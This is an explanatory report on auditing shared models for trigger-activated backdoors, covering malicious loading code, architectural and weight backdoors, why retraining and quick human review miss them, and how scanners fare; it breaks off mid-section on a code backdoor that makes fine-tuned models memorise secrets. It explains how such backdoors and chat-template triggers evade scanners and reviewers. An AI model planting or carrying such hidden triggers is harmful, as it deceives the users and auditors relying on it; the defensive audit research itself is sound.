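# Auditing model code and hidden-state trajectories for trigger-activated behaviour in shared models

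## What a downloaded model contains and how it can hide a trigger

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output using millions or billions of numbers set during training. Most organisations start from a model that someone else has uploaded to a model hub, a public website for sharing models, rather than training one from scratch. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the best-known hub, had about 2.1 million models in January 2026.

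A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that stays inactive until a particular feature, the trigger, appears in the input. An input is called triggered if it contains the trigger and clean if it doesn't. Auditing a model for backdoors means searching its files for them before anyone relies on the model, or watching its internal calculations for signs of them during use.

Suppose a company wants to record who drives on its private road. It downloads a model that reads licence plates from photographs, fine-tunes it (continues its training) on pictures from its own camera, and installs it at the gate. The person who uploaded the model often drives on the road and wants to stay out of the records. The model reads plates correctly unless a certain sticker is beside the plate, in which case it reports a wrong number. The driver and the sticker in this example come from *Architectural Neural Backdoors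 from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024).

### The parts of a model artifact

The company downloaded a folder containing several kinds of file. A model artifact is everything that the uploader distributes as one model.

| Part | What it holds | What the computer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training has set | Reads them as data, though some file formats also carry instructions that run on loading |
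| Configuration | Settings such as the number of layers | Reads it as data, and uses it to choose which code to run |
| Model code | Program files that define how the weights apply to an input | Executes it on loading and again for every input |
| Exported graph | The model as a network of elementary operations, usually with the weights included | Carries out the operations for every input |
| Tokenizer | Rules for cutting text into numbered pieces | Usually reads it as data; some repositories ship it as a program |
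| Chat template | A short program that arranges a conversation into one text | Executes it at every call |

In a February 2026 post about a backdoor scanner, Microsoft divides a language model more simply into weights and the code that turns them into outputs. For an auditor, the distinction between data and code is less clear, and files that are hard to classify as one or the other deserve some attention.

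Some models need their own Python code because a configuration file can describe a network made of standard layers, but not one with a new kind of layer. Siddiq and colleagues give the example of a researcher who invents a new positional encoding, the part of a language model that represents word order. Without the accompanying code, every user would have to rebuild the design by hand. About 45,000 of the repositories in their study include custom code.

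Exporting a model as a computation graph leaves out its Python code. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes ONNX, a common format for such graphs, as an open standard that records a model's operators, shapes and data types so that many systems can run it. The graph's edges show where the result of each operation goes. Exporting limits an attacker to operations that the receiving system supports, but it does not remove trigger logic built from these ordinary operations.

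The tokenizer and chat template belong to language models; a plate reader instead has a step that resizes and rescales photographs. A chat template marks which words came from the user and which from the system's operator. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) shows that a modified template can also insert hidden instructions into the text when a trigger phrase appears, without any change to the weights. The altered models passed all the automated security scans on the largest open hub. Because this kind of backdoor is outside the network, an auditor who checked only the weights and model code would miss it.

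### From the hub to a running model

Transformers, Hugging Face's software library, is a common route from a hub to a working model. Hugging Face's *Loading models* and Hugging Face's *Customizing models* between them describe the sequence:

1. The user's program calls a loading function with the name of a repository, and the library downloads the configuration.
2. The library chooses the model code. If the configuration names an architecture that Transformers already includes, the library uses its own copy. If the repository brings its own architecture, an entry in the configuration points to Python classes in the repository, and loading goes ahead only if the user has set `trust_remote_code` to true.
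3. The code builds the model's skeleton, with random or empty values where the weights will go.
4. The library opens the weight file, preferring the safetensors format where the repository has one, and copies the numbers into the skeleton.
5. For each input the program then calls the model's `forward` method, which applies the layers.

The `trust_remote_code` setting lets the user run whatever Python the repository supplies, without checking that code. According to Siddiq and colleagues, the files then run with full system privileges, so they can do anything that other programs on the user's account can do, such as reading files or opening network connections. The setting is off by default, and Hugging Face advises turning it on only for repositories that the user trusts and whose code the user has read. Hugging Face also recommends requesting a specific commit, which is a fixed version of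 the repository, because an uploader can otherwise replace the files after the user has read them.

Leaving the setting off has not always been enough. *CVE-2026-5241*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), records a flaw in version 5.2.0 of Transformers that let a model's configuration override the user's refusal. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists another flaw in *CVE-2026-4372* (2026). Before version 5.3.0, a malicious configuration file could make the library download and run an attacker's code. In September 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, published a note on a milder flaw reported by Prasanna Dabi. One loading path saved a repository's Python file to disk before checking for consent, although the file still could not run without it. Version 5.17.0 fixed that flaw. Both serious flaws began in a configuration file,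 which most people would class as plain data.

Loading a weight file can also run code. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, has long saved weights in it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out in order. Some of those instructions import a function by name and call it. They normally reassemble arrays of numbers, but a malicious file can name a function that runs system commands during loading, before the model has processed any photographs. The documentation for Python's *pickle* warns users never to open pickled data from an untrusted source.

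Two remedies limit the code that a weight file can run when it is loaded. Since version 2.6, PyTorch by default reads weight files with a restricted loader that calls only approved functions and imports nothing new. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, this loader does not stop files designed to crash the program, and memory corruption might still be possible. The safetensors format contains no instructions, and PyTorch's *Safetensors* confirms that loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code. In the layout described in Hugging Face's *safetensors*, the first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists each tensor (an array of numbers) with its name, number type, shape and position. The raw numbers fill the rest of the file. Apart from optional text notes in the header, the file can hold only tensors.

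That guarantee covers only the loading step. The safetensors library does not check the values stored in the file, so a file whose values encode a response to a sticker is still a valid safetensors file.

### The forward pass and the hidden state

One run of an input through the network is a forward pass. The network applies its layers in turn, each taking the previous layer's result. If h₁ is the first layer, h₂ the second and so on, then for an input x the result after layer l is

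φₗ(x) = hₗ(hₗ₋₁(…h₁(x)…)).

The vector φₗ(x) is the hidden state after layer l for input x. The hidden-state trajectory of x is the sequence φ₁(x), φ₂(x), … up to the last layer, or a sequence of measurements on those vectors. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can record this trajectory, because the Transformers library can load models in a bare form that outputs hidden states.

PyTorch's documentation contains a toy model small enough to work through by hand. Its first layer combines four input numbers into two, its second replaces any negative value with zero, and its third combines the two into a single output. With the documentation's weights and the input (1, 1, 0, 0), the hidden state is (0.626, −0.178) after the first layer and (0.626, 0) after the second, and the output is 0.298.

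The weight file of this model holds 13 numbers, all from the first and third layers. The zeroing step has no weights, so it appears only in the model code. Without that step, the same 13 numbers would give an output of 0.237. An operation can therefore change a model's output without appearing in the weight file, so trigger logic can sit in the model code.

Most large models, including the transformers behind today's language models, add one refinement. A layer does not replace the hidden state with something new. It reads the current state, computes a correction and adds the correction on:

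rₗ = rₗ₋₁ + gₗ(rₗ₋₁),

where gₗ is the computation inside layer l. Researchers call the running total r the residual stream. A document that passes from desk to desk, with each clerk adding notes and nobody erasing any, is a fair picture of it. In a language model every token, meaning every numbered piece of text, has its own running total, and the attention layers copy information from one token's total to another's.

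Hidden states are a natural place to look for an active trigger. If the sticker changes the plate number that the model outputs, the model's intermediate calculations must differ from those for the same car without the sticker. But any sticker, or a patch of mud, changes the hidden states a little, so a monitor has to distinguish changes caused by a backdoor from those caused by ordinary variation between photographs.

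### Malware, architectural backdoors and weight backdoors

Langford and colleagues define a backdoor as hidden, unauthorised functionality in a network that an attacker can activate with a trigger, and a trigger as a modification to the original input. On a clean input x, the model f gives the right answer, f(x) = y. When the attacker adds the trigger τ, the model gives a wrong answer, f(x ⊕ τ) = ŷ. In the gate example, x is the photograph, τ is the sticker, y is the true plate number and ŷ is the false one. The attack is targeted if the attacker chose ŷ in advance and untargeted if any wrong number will do.

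Three different things can be wrong with the plate reader, and discussions of model security often run them together.

Malware attacks the computer that loads the model. A pickle or Python file in the artifact might steal the company's passwords while the model loads. The plate reader itself may work flawlessly, since the attacker uses the model only to deliver the malware.

An architectural backdoor sits in the model code or the computation graph and alters the model's answers without interfering with the computer that runs it. Langford and colleagues describe it as having one component that detects the trigger and another that feeds the result back into the rest of the model. Both consist of arithmetic that neural networks normally contain, so a scan for network connections or system commands will not detect them.

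A weight backdoor is stored in the model's weights. An attacker can add it by training the model on photographs in which the sticker is paired with a wrong plate number, or by editing the weights directly. The model code can be the standard version.

Microsoft's post classes tampering with code as malware and hidden behaviour as a problem with weights, so the architectural backdoor fits neither category. This matters because each problem needs a different remedy. Suppose the company runs its plate reader in a sandbox, a closed environment without access to other files or the network. That would contain malware, but it wouldn't stop the sticker from triggering the backdoor, because the sandbox has to let the model report plate numbers.

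If the company instead discards the weights and retrains from scratch on its own photographs, a weight backdoor disappears, but an architectural backdoor survives because the model code doesn't change. Langford and colleagues built trigger detectors with no learned parameters so that they would survive retraining. Replacing the model code with a trusted implementation of the same architecture, while keeping the downloaded weights, removes an architectural backdoor but leaves a weight backdoor in place. Lighter retraining is less dependable than retraining from scratch, even against weight backdoors. Microsoft cites work by the AI company Anthropic in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove a trigger-activated behaviour from language models.

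### Why benchmarks do not reveal an inactive backdoor

The road company will test its plate reader before using it. It runs the reader on photographs with known plate numbers and finds that, say, 98 per cent of the readings are correct. Langford and colleagues assume that the victim tests the model this way, on their own data, and deploys it if the score is good.

A benchmark score depends only on the model's outputs for the inputs in the benchmark. If a backdoored model gives the same output as a model without a backdoor on every input that lacks the trigger, the two get identical scores on every benchmark that lacks it, however large or difficult the benchmark is. This holds whether the backdoor is in the architecture, the weights or an altered chat template.

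An attacker can choose a trigger so rare that a test set is unlikely to contain it. If one photograph in a million shows the sticker, a random test set of 10,000 photographs has a 99 per cent chance of containing none. If one triggered photograph did appear, it would lower the score by only a hundredth of a percentage point, and the company would treat it as an ordinary misread plate. Testing every possible trigger is also infeasible, because a black-and-white patch of only 20 by 20 pixels can take more than 10¹²⁰ forms.

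Some backdoors affect a model even on clean inputs. The first architectural backdoor, which Bober-Irizar and colleagues presented in 2023, responded weakly to ordinary images and slightly reduced the model's accuracy. A drop that small is easy to mistake for normal variation between training runs.

### What an audit can ask, and how to score the answer

An auditor can check whether the downloaded model contains trigger logic by reading its code, inspecting its computation graph or searching its weights before the plate reader goes into service. Finding trigger logic is conclusive, but a search that finds none is weaker evidence. How much weaker depends on how often the same search succeeds on models with deliberately planted backdoors.

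While the model is in use, a monitor examines the hidden states for each incoming photograph to check whether that input activated a backdoor. The monitor can catch a backdoor that every earlier inspection missed, but only once someone uses the trigger.

Ruling out such logic is the hardest task because it requires a proof that holds for every possible input. Even then, the proof establishes only the property it states. For instance, a proof that one user's photograph cannot affect another user's result would not rule out logic triggered by the sticker.

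Three measures recur in the evidence on the first two questions. Suppose a monitor gives each photograph a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Four triggered photographs get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five clean ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The operator flags everything above 0.5.

- The **detection rate** is the share of triggered inputs that the monitor flags: three of four, or 75 per cent.
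- The **false-positive rate** is the share of clean inputs that it flags: one of five, or 20 per cent.
- The **AUROC** is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. There are 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the triggered photograph has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85.

Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would catch all four triggered photographs but also flag two of the five clean ones. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. An AUROC of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance. The same definitions apply to checks that examine whole models instead of inputs, with backdoored and clean models in place of triggered and clean photographs.

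A monitor can have a high AUROC and still raise too many false alarms to be practical. If the gate camera photographs 10,000 cars a day, ten of them with the sticker, a monitor with a 90 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false-positive rate will raise nine correct alarms and about a hundred false ones each day. On a hub, a scanner with the same false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 21,000 of 2.1 million clean models.

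All three measures also depend on which backdoors the researchers tested. An adaptive attacker, who knows the check and designs the backdoor to pass it, can lower the detection rate far below the published figure without changing the false-positive rate.

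## People reading model code for hidden triggers

Model code is ordinary text, so the most direct way to look for an architectural backdoor is to have someone read the code. The road company could hand the plate reader's Python files to one of its programmers and ask whether anything looks wrong. Hugging Face's advice to read a repository's code before running it relies on people being able to spot such problems. Two small experiments have tested this ability, and reviewers usually missed the backdoor in both.

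### The first architectural backdoor

Until 2022, nearly all published backdoors were weight backdoors, which a user could remove by discarding the weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues instead put a backdoor in the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and connections that the model code defines. They presented the work in 2023 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference.

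They took an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into categories, and added a connection from the input image to a layer near the end. A fixed calculation on that connection produced a large number if the image contained a small checkerboard of black and white pixels, and a number close to zero otherwise. The large number overwhelmed the later layer's normal values. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, the backdoored model classified 80.2 per cent of clean images correctly, against 81.4 per cent for an ordinary model. With the checkerboard in the corner of the image, its accuracy fell to 10.0 per cent, the same as random guessing.

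This design could ruin an answer but not replace it with one the attacker chose, responded only to a checkerboard, and used operations that the ONNX graph format did not support. Langford and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the first paper, removed all of these limits in a 2024 preprint that appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. Their trigger can be any pattern, and the attacker can choose the false answer and add the backdoor to an already trained model. They built twelve versions and tested them on CIFAR-10, where every version worked on all the triggered images without reducing accuracy on clean ones.

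### Detecting the trigger, carrying the signal and feeding it back

An architectural backdoor has to detect the trigger, carry the result to another point in the model, and feed it back in there. Langford and colleagues treat these as three separate jobs. In the plate reader, the detector might compute a single number from the photograph, 1 if the sticker is there and 0 if it isn't. That number then has to reach a point where it can change the reported plate.

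The detector can only work on data that the attacker knows how to interpret. This includes the raw photograph, because a sticker looks the same whatever the weights are, and the model's final scores, because the attacker knows which score belongs to which character. It also includes the output of any component that will stay frozen during training. The hidden states in between are generally unsuitable because they depend on the weights, and an attacker who expects the company to retrain the model can't predict the new weights.

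The signal's path can vary more, and Langford and colleagues distinguish three kinds. The figures below are for their twelve test versions.

| Signal path | How the signal reaches the model's answer | Lines of code added | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Along its own connection, bypassing the model's layers | 6–9 | 4.3–6.0% |
| Shared | Through the model's own layers, mixed in with the ordinary data | 6–8 if untargeted, over 100 if targeted | 3.5–4.5%, but over 11,000% in one targeted version |
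| Interleaved | Partly through the model's layers and partly around them, with several detectors that together form the main one | 15–22 | 6.2–8.0% |

A separate path, which the 2022 backdoor used, is the simplest to build. It is also the easiest to recognise, because the code must include a connection from the input that skips most of the network. A shared path needs no such connection, but the signal must pass through layers whose weights the attacker doesn't control. This makes it hard to force a particular answer, which is why the targeted versions are so long.

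Langford and colleagues think interleaved paths could be very difficult to detect. Each piece of an interleaved backdoor is a small calculation that does little by itself, so a reviewer who finds one has to connect it with pieces elsewhere in the file to understand what they do together. Langford and colleagues base this judgement on the design. Their study of human reviewers covered all the types of backdoor they had developed, but they reported the results by model rather than by path, so the results don't show whether interleaved paths were harder to detect.

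### Why retraining leaves the logic in place

Suppose f is the plate reader without a backdoor, and d* is a detector that equals 1 when the sticker is in the photograph x and 0 when it isn't. Langford and colleagues describe a backdoored model f* as

f*(x) = f(x)(1 − d*(x)).

The bracket equals 1 on a clean photograph, so f* gives the same scores as f. On a triggered photograph it equals 0, which makes every score 0. A character that the plate reader had scored 0.9 for "7" and 0.1 for "1" now scores 0 for both, and nothing in the photograph affects which character comes out.

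All the learnable parameters are in f, and the detector has none. Retraining can make f better or worse at reading plates, but the code still multiplies the result by zero on a triggered photograph.

It might seem that the company could train the backdoor away by including some photographs of stickered cars with the right plate numbers attached. The formula shows why that fails. Training adjusts each weight w according to how much a small change in w would change the output, and here that quantity is

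∂f*/∂w = (1 − d*(x)) · ∂f/∂w.

For a triggered photograph, the gradient is zero for every weight, so the model learns nothing from the example. When the photograph is clean, the extra factor in the gradient is 1, and training proceeds as it would without the backdoor. Langford and colleagues confirmed this by training backdoored and ordinary models from the same random starting point. The resulting weights were identical bit for bit, so examining the weights alone would not have revealed the backdoor.

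Real detectors may give small non-zero values on clean inputs, but the effect is usually minor. When Langford and colleagues added detectors with an average error of 0.1 to a trained model, one of three designs lowered its accuracy from 93.0 to 90.8 per cent and the other two did not lower it.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues had already pointed out that a detector that fires often on clean images is a bigger problem for the attacker. The model's ordinary weights can then learn to cancel the signal, for instance by computing the same quantity and subtracting it. When they used a search program to design backdoored architectures, further training removed every backdoor within a few passes through the data, except some whose triggers could not occur in a real image. They concluded that a durable architectural backdoor needs a direct route from input to output with no learnable parameters.

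Their own hand-built version met that condition, and they compared it with two weight backdoors, one planted through poisoned training data and the other by editing the weights. They first fine-tuned a classifier of German traffic signs on Belgian ones. One pass through the new data removed the edited backdoor, and the poisoned one faded slowly, but the architectural one kept working. In a harsher test, they reset every weight to a random value and trained the network on photographs of celebrities. Neither weight backdoor had any effect afterwards, but the architectural one still reduced accuracy to chance, and one retrained model identified every face with the trigger as Will Smith.

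Defenders can use training against such a backdoor by putting new trainable layers around the model instead of retraining the layers inside it. Langford and colleagues call this a weight sandbox. One layer alters the photograph slightly before the rest of the model receives it, so that the sticker no longer matches the pattern the detector responds to, and another layer adjusts the output. In their tests, this disrupted the backdoors with little loss of accuracy. However, the trigger logic is still in the code, and another, unknown pattern could activate it.

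### Where a reviewer should look

A reviewer who knows how these backdoors work does not need to read every line equally closely. The detector needs data that the attacker can interpret, so Langford and colleagues suggest tracing the raw input, the final output and any frozen component through the code, and checking that nothing unexpected happens to them before they reach the trainable layers. In a typical network, only a few blocks handle such data directly. In 2022, Bober-Irizar and colleagues proposed the blunter rule of rejecting any architecture with the kind of input-to-output connection their backdoor needed. They were fairly optimistic then that simple checks would be enough.

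Model code varies a great deal for innocent reasons, which makes hidden triggers harder to spot. Langford and colleagues give the example of ResNet18, a widely used image classifier. The version on PyTorch's model hub differs from both the original paper's design and a popular community version, so a departure from the published architecture isn't suspicious in itself. Engineers also use search programs to find networks that run fast on particular hardware, and the resulting code contains too many unexplained constants and odd combinations of operations for a reviewer to query each one.

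The attacker can also anticipate the obvious checks. An `if` statement that tests for one specific input would stand out in a model file, and Langford and colleagues assume that the victim looks for such signs. The backdoor consists of ordinary operations, so the reviewer has to work out what a group of them computes, which takes much longer than recognising a forbidden operation.

### Eleven reviewers at one university

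To test how well people find backdoors in model code, Langford and colleagues recruited 11 participants from a university computer science department. Five were undergraduates, one was a graduate and five were PhD candidates in fields related to machine learning. The researchers wrote six new backdoors, each in a different well-known image model, and designed them to be hard to spot.

In the first part, the participants knew nothing about backdoors. They looked at the code of two models for a minute each, said which they preferred and gave a reason. In 36 of these comparisons, one model had a backdoor, and participants chose it 12 times (33 per cent). Their reasons were mostly about simplicity, coding style and whether they had seen the model before. They rarely mentioned the backdoor code, and when they did, they quickly dismissed it.

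The 33 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the models in each pair had different architectures. Nobody preferred the backdoored MobileNetV2 to the clean MNASNet in seven comparisons, but four out of five people preferred the backdoored SwinTransformer to the clean MaxViT. In a pair where neither model had a backdoor, all ten participants chose the same one. The figure therefore reflects which models were paired at least as much as the backdoors. It does show that a backdoor didn't stop people from choosing a model they liked.

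In the second part, the researchers explained what an architectural backdoor does and warned that the models might contain one. Participants then had two minutes per model to point out anything suspicious, and could use PyCharm, a common code editor. According to the abstract, developers could "only identify suspicious components in common model definitions as backdoors in 37% of cases".

Those cases are reviews of backdoored models. Across the six models, reviewers made 11 correct identifications in 30 reviews (37 per cent), although Langford and colleagues elsewhere give the count as 10 out of 55, which includes 25 reviews of clean models. The figure is a share of reviews, and at least ten of the eleven reviewers were students, but Childress and colleagues' 2025 survey misreports it as the share of professional reviewers who noticed the backdoor.

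The average also hides large differences between the backdoors. Participants found the one in EfficientNetV2 in four of five reviews, the one in ConvNeXt in four of six, and the one in GoogLeNet in one of eight. An attacker would prefer a backdoor like the one in GoogLeNet, so the average is a poor guide to how reviewers would do against someone who had first tested the backdoor on a few colleagues.

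False alarms were about as common as correct identifications. Participants suspected something in 10 of the 25 reviews of clean models, and they pointed to harmless components in more than half of the reviews of backdoored ones. They most often suspected standard code that downloads pre-trained weights from a web address, and next most often a step that rescales images using fixed numbers. Neither was a backdoor, though both were reasonable to suspect, since a downloaded weight file can carry a weight backdoor. When participants did identify an architectural backdoor, they had little confidence in their answer about half the time.

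### Fourteen reviewers and two vision-language models

Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, repeated the exercise with larger and more recent models. These models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP, handle pictures and text together. Qwen3-VL can answer questions about an image, and the researchers used BLIP to find images that match a description. Whenever a trigger appears in the text, their backdoor adds a steering vector to a hidden state. This fixed vector pushes the model towards a chosen behaviour.

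The later study had 14 participants: a master's student, ten PhD students and three people from industry. Each received four files: clean and backdoored versions of the model code for Qwen3-VL and for BLIP. Both files in a pair defined the same model, so the comparison was better controlled than in the earlier study. The backdoor made up 1 to 1.5 per cent of each backdoored file.

Participants first had 15 minutes to look through the files and choose the version of each model they preferred, with no mention of security. Eight of the 14 chose the backdoored Qwen3-VL and ten chose the backdoored BLIP. They explained their choices by coding style, how the files imported other code, how modular the design seemed and what looked like additional features, and nobody raised a security concern.

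The researchers then told participants that there might be an architectural backdoor, described roughly how one behaves, and gave them five more minutes. One participant found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL. Nobody found the one in BLIP, and several people marked standard components as suspicious instead.

### What samples this small can support

Both teams warn against reading their percentages as general detection rates. Langford and colleagues call their results anecdotal evidence and say statistical inference is impossible. They collected the answers in conversation with each participant, which may have influenced what people said. Briglia and colleagues describe their findings as qualitative.

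Fourteen participants are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Even if they had been a random sample of practitioners, one success would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 34 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval). For BLIP, where nobody succeeded, the true rate could be as high as 23 per cent. In fact, most participants were PhD students from two university departments.

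The preferences are even weaker evidence. Fourteen tosses of a fair coin produce ten or more heads about 9 per cent of the time, so the votes don't establish that people prefer backdoored code. But they make it unlikely that such code will put off reviewers who aren't thinking about security, which is enough for an attacker.

The success rate fell from 11 in 30 reviews to 1 in 28 between the two studies, a gap that is probably too large to be luck. However, the models, backdoors, participants and time limits all differed, and the studies can't separate the effects of these differences. The drop therefore doesn't establish that backdoors have become harder to find.

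These studies can support the narrower claim that a quick review without findings doesn't clear a file. One counterexample would be enough to show this, and the studies contain dozens of cases in which people with relevant training looked at the right file, knew that a backdoor might be there, and did not see it.

Warnings help a lot in ordinary code review. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them with at least three years of professional experience, to review code containing two well-known kinds of security flaw: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an outdated encryption method. Asking the reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a flaw. A security checklist, even one tailored to the flaws in the code, added no significant further benefit.

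In the study by Briglia and colleagues, the warning and the extra time together raised the number of successful reviewers from none to one. The most likely explanation is that a warning helps people use knowledge they already have. Many programmers know that certain encryption methods are unsafe and will notice one if they are looking for it, but few have ever seen an architectural backdoor, and they can't tell from a short description of its behaviour what it looks like among hundreds of lines of tensor arithmetic. This is a guess, because nobody has run the experiment with reviewers who had practised on examples.

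### Would a real review go better or worse?

Briglia and colleagues gave the participants the files that contained the backdoor, whereas a company that downloads a model may have to search a whole repository and the packages it depends on. The researchers stress this difference and describe their setting as favourable to the defender. The participants also received an explicit warning, which few real reviewers get.

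In other respects the participants were at a disadvantage, mainly because they had little time. Briglia and colleagues added about 19 lines to the Qwen3-VL code, which they said was less than 1.5 per cent of the file, so the file must have had more than 1,250 lines. Participants had twenty minutes for four files. If they divided the time equally, they would have had to read four lines a second to finish this one. Langford and colleagues allowed only two minutes per model. A paid auditor might spend days on the same code and could run parts of it to see what they compute. Neither study measured what such an auditor would find, so the results are better evidence about a quick look before installation than about a serious audit.

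Adding more reviewers is less promising than it seems, because it would also increase false alarms. If each reviewer independently had a 37 per cent chance of finding a backdoor, there would be a 90 per cent chance that at least one of five would find it. But if each also had a 40 per cent chance of suspecting something in a clean model, at least one of the five would raise a false alarm on 92 per cent of clean models. The company would then have to investigate nearly every model it downloaded. Reviewers are also unlikely to be independent. All 14 people missed the backdoor in BLIP, which suggests that a fifteenth with the same training would probably have missed it too.

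A trusted copy of the original file would help far more. Standard software can compare two versions of a file and show only the lines that differ, which would have cut the Qwen3-VL review from over a thousand lines to roughly twenty. The participants in the 2026 study had the clean version but weren't told which one it was. Some may well have noticed the extra code and taken it for an improvement, since participants mentioned additional features as a reason for their choice. If the clean file had been labelled, they would have known which lines needed explaining.

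If a model uses a well-known architecture, the company can compare its code with a copy from the original developers. This method fails when the uploader developed a new architecture themselves, because there is no earlier version to compare the code with.

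## Automated scanners and AI auditors on model code

Few companies have days to spend reading a model's code, so many will leave the search to software. Programmers have long used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to find security flaws. They can now also ask a language model to review the code. Both can catch malware in a model repository, but the evidence is much less encouraging for code that only changes the model's calculations.

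### From a repository to a list of alerts

Suppose the plate reader comes with a dozen Python files. A scanner first has to work out which ones will run. The Transformers library runs some files when it loads the model, such as the one that defines the model's layers, while an old training script in the same folder may never run.

Siddiq and colleagues made this distinction for about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing platforms. They started from the files that normally run when a model is loaded, which they identified by names such as `tokenizer.py` or names beginning with `modeling_`. A program called JARVIS then built a call graph of every function those files could call, directly or through other functions. The researchers discarded all code outside the graph, which reduced 128,487 Python files to 67,009.

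A call graph can miss code because the functions a Python program calls and the files it imports may not be determined until it runs. Siddiq and colleagues therefore treat their counts as lower bounds.

Where an analysis starts also affects which files it covers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that posed as an OpenAI release. Its file `loader.py` fetched and ran malware that steals information from Windows computers. The repository included instructions for users to run this file themselves, so an analysis that starts from the files the library loads would miss it unless one of those files called it.

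The scanning tools then compare the remaining code with lists of known problems. Bandit parses each file and looks for risky elements, such as passwords written into the code or functions that load pickled data. Semgrep's rules describe the structure of risky code. CodeQL also tracks how data moves through a program, so its rules can check whether text from an outsider reaches a system command. YARA, which malware researchers use, ignores the code's structure and searches for particular strings and byte sequences. Siddiq and colleagues ran it with 7,657 rules from public collections.

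### What four tools found on five platforms

The table gives the share of custom-code repositories in which each tool raised at least one alert. OpenMMLab had only 16 such repositories and PyTorch Hub 26, so those columns give counts instead.

| Tool | Hugging Face | OpenCSG | ModelScope | OpenMMLab | PyTorch Hub | Most frequent alert on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 7.7% | 31.9% | 6.7% | 12 | 12 | An `assert` statement (78% of alerts) |
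| Semgrep | 4.6% | 4.5% | 15.9% | 2 | 10 | Unsafe use of NumPy data in PyTorch (42%) |
| CodeQL | 5.2% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0 | 0 | A comparison whose timing could reveal a secret (98%) |
| YARA | 7.0% | 0.4% | 6.3% | 12 | 3 | The signature of a 3D file format (83%) |

Most of these alerts are not signs of an attack. An `assert` statement stops a program when a condition fails, and careful programmers use it often. Bandit is usually right about what it flags (its precision was about 91 per cent in an earlier test), but a correct alert about an `assert` statement does not help the road company determine whether there is a backdoor.

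CodeQL's results may reflect the two meanings of "token", which is a secret credential in web programming and a piece of text in a language model. A rule that looks for careless handling of secrets could treat text tokens as credentials. Siddiq and colleagues did not test this explanation.

YARA's matches are also weak evidence. After the 3D format, the most common matches were references to virtual machines, which malware sometimes looks for to avoid researchers. Siddiq and colleagues say in their results that such matches do not confirm malicious behaviour, but in their conclusion they call them malicious code.

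Semgrep's alerts deserve more attention. About 65 per cent of the weaknesses it classified on Hugging Face involved loading untrusted data in formats such as pickle, and another 19 per cent involved running text as code. Both can let an attacker take over the computer running the code, even if the uploader meant no harm.

The platforms do little to contain custom code. As of October 2025, only Hugging Face, of the five, had documented automatic scanning. It checks every upload for malware, dangerous pickle files and leaked passwords, and uses scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. OpenMMLab relies on its maintainers to review contributions. PyTorch Hub asks users whether they trust a repository, ModelScope shows a warning after the download, and OpenCSG publishes community guidelines. None of the five had a comprehensive sandbox for code that runs during loading.

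Hugging Face's scanners mostly inspect weight files. Siddiq and colleagues ran four such tools on their collection and got no alerts for any code that could run when a model is loaded. Scanners can also miss malicious weight files. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports that two models with malicious pickle files passed the hub's checks and apparently went unnoticed for more than eight months. Either would have given an outsider remote access to the user's computer. Hugging Face then removed them and improved its pickle scanner.

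### Why trigger arithmetic raises no alert

The rules in these tools mostly describe how a program interacts with its environment. Code that steals a file has to open it and send it over the network. An attacker can try to hide the calls that do this but can't avoid making them. Python offers a limited number of functions for these operations, so a scanner can list them.

The plate reader's code includes two harmless steps. One records the time of each photograph by running a system command. The other brightens dark photographs, whose pixel values range from 0 to 1. It subtracts the average pixel value from 0.5, replaces any negative result with zero, and adds the result to every pixel. A photograph with an average of 0.2 becomes 0.3 brighter, while one with an average of 0.7 does not change.

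Bandit would flag the first step, because it has rules for commands run through a system shell. It has no rule for the second, which is an average, a subtraction, a maximum and an addition. Yet the second step works as a condition, because it changes dark photographs and leaves others alone, even without an `if` statement. A step that responded to a sticker could use equally ordinary operations. It would differ in what its numbers mean when applied to a photograph, which a rule that matches function names can't take into account.

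A scanner could instead look for suspicious combinations of operations. Langford and colleagues considered a blocklist of combinations that can detect a trigger, but concluded that it would never be complete because the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the number of operations. They also suggest banning any sequence of several operations without learned parameters. A platform would have to exempt legitimate components of this form, such as the Mish activation function. Such a rule is easier to apply to a computation graph than to Python code.

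### Thirty AI audits of code that stole secrets

A language model can do more than match patterns, because it can describe what code computes and assess whether that makes sense. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested both automated scanners and AI auditors on their own attack.

Their malicious model code makes a language model memorise secrets, such as passwords for online services, from the private data a company uses to fine-tune it. The attacker later retrieves the secrets by sending the finished model particular queries. In the main tests, the attacker recovered more than 98 per cent of the planted secrets exactly. The code never contacts the attacker during training, so a scanner has no network call to find, and a sandbox would not prevent the theft.

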